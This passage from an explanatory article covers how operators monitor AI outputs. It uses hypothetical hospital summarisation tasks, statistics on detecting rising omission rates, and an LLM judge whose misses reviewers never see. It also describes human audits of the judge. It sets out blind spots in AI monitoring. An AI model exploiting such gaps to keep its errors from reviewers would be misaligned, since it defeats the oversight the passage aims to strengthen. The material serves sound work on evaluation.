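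In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarize hospital stays, write notes from doctors' visits and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for any one task to reveal a pattern. When the hospital combines the error reports from all three, it finds that the omissions occur when the input is too long, and it can fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

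A hypothetical example shows why combining the tasks can help. Suppose 2% of outputs normally omit something important, and reviewers check 150 outputs from each of three tasks. They would expect three omissions per task. If the rate doubled, they would typically find six, but they would also find six or more about 8% of the time when the rate hadn't changed. If the rate doubled in all three tasks, they would typically find 18 omissions in total instead of nine. They would find 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time if the rate hadn't changed.

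Combining the tasks can also hide a problem that affects only one of them. If the rate doubled only for discharge instructions, the total would rise from nine to 12, which could easily be due to chance. Li found the same weakness in an experiment on a mild decline in only one topic. A monitor that combined all the topics never detected the decline, while one that tracked each topic separately could. A hospital therefore needs to monitor the tasks both together and separately. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses, such as recommending treatment without a clinician's involvement, need individual monitoring. They propose their approach but report no trial of it.

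### What reviewers miss if they see only flagged cases

Judge A would flag 6,000 of the invented assistant's answers a week, and reviewers would confirm about 3,000 as wrong. Judge A would miss another 1,000 wrong answers, and no reviewer would see them. Like Meta's audit of removals, this review would measure precision (50%) but not recall.

The operator might even think the assistant had improved when in fact the judge had got worse. If Judge A began to miss half of the errors instead of a quarter, reviewers would confirm 2,000 a week instead of 3,000. The assistant would appear to make a third fewer errors, although it still made 4,000 a week.

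Kellogg and colleagues call for people to check the judge periodically too, or "audit the auditor." These audits can reveal errors the judge missed only if they include answers it passed. About 1.1% of the answers that Judge A passes are wrong, so a random sample of 300 of them would contain about three errors. One such audit gives only a rough estimate of recall, so the operator would have to combine several weeks of audits. Even the original result, in which Judge A caught 12 of 16 errors, is consistent with a recall anywhere between 48% and 93%.

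*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working version of this check. Each week, people grade about 300 AI-written explanations of recommendations. The sample includes explanations that the AI judge passed unchanged, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer items. If the judge's agreement with people falls outside the range seen among the people themselves, the team adjusts the judge's instructions, and a person approves the changes before release. Agreement stayed within that range throughout a large live test, but the reviewers kept finding kinds of failure that the agreement score didn't show, some of which required new grading rules.
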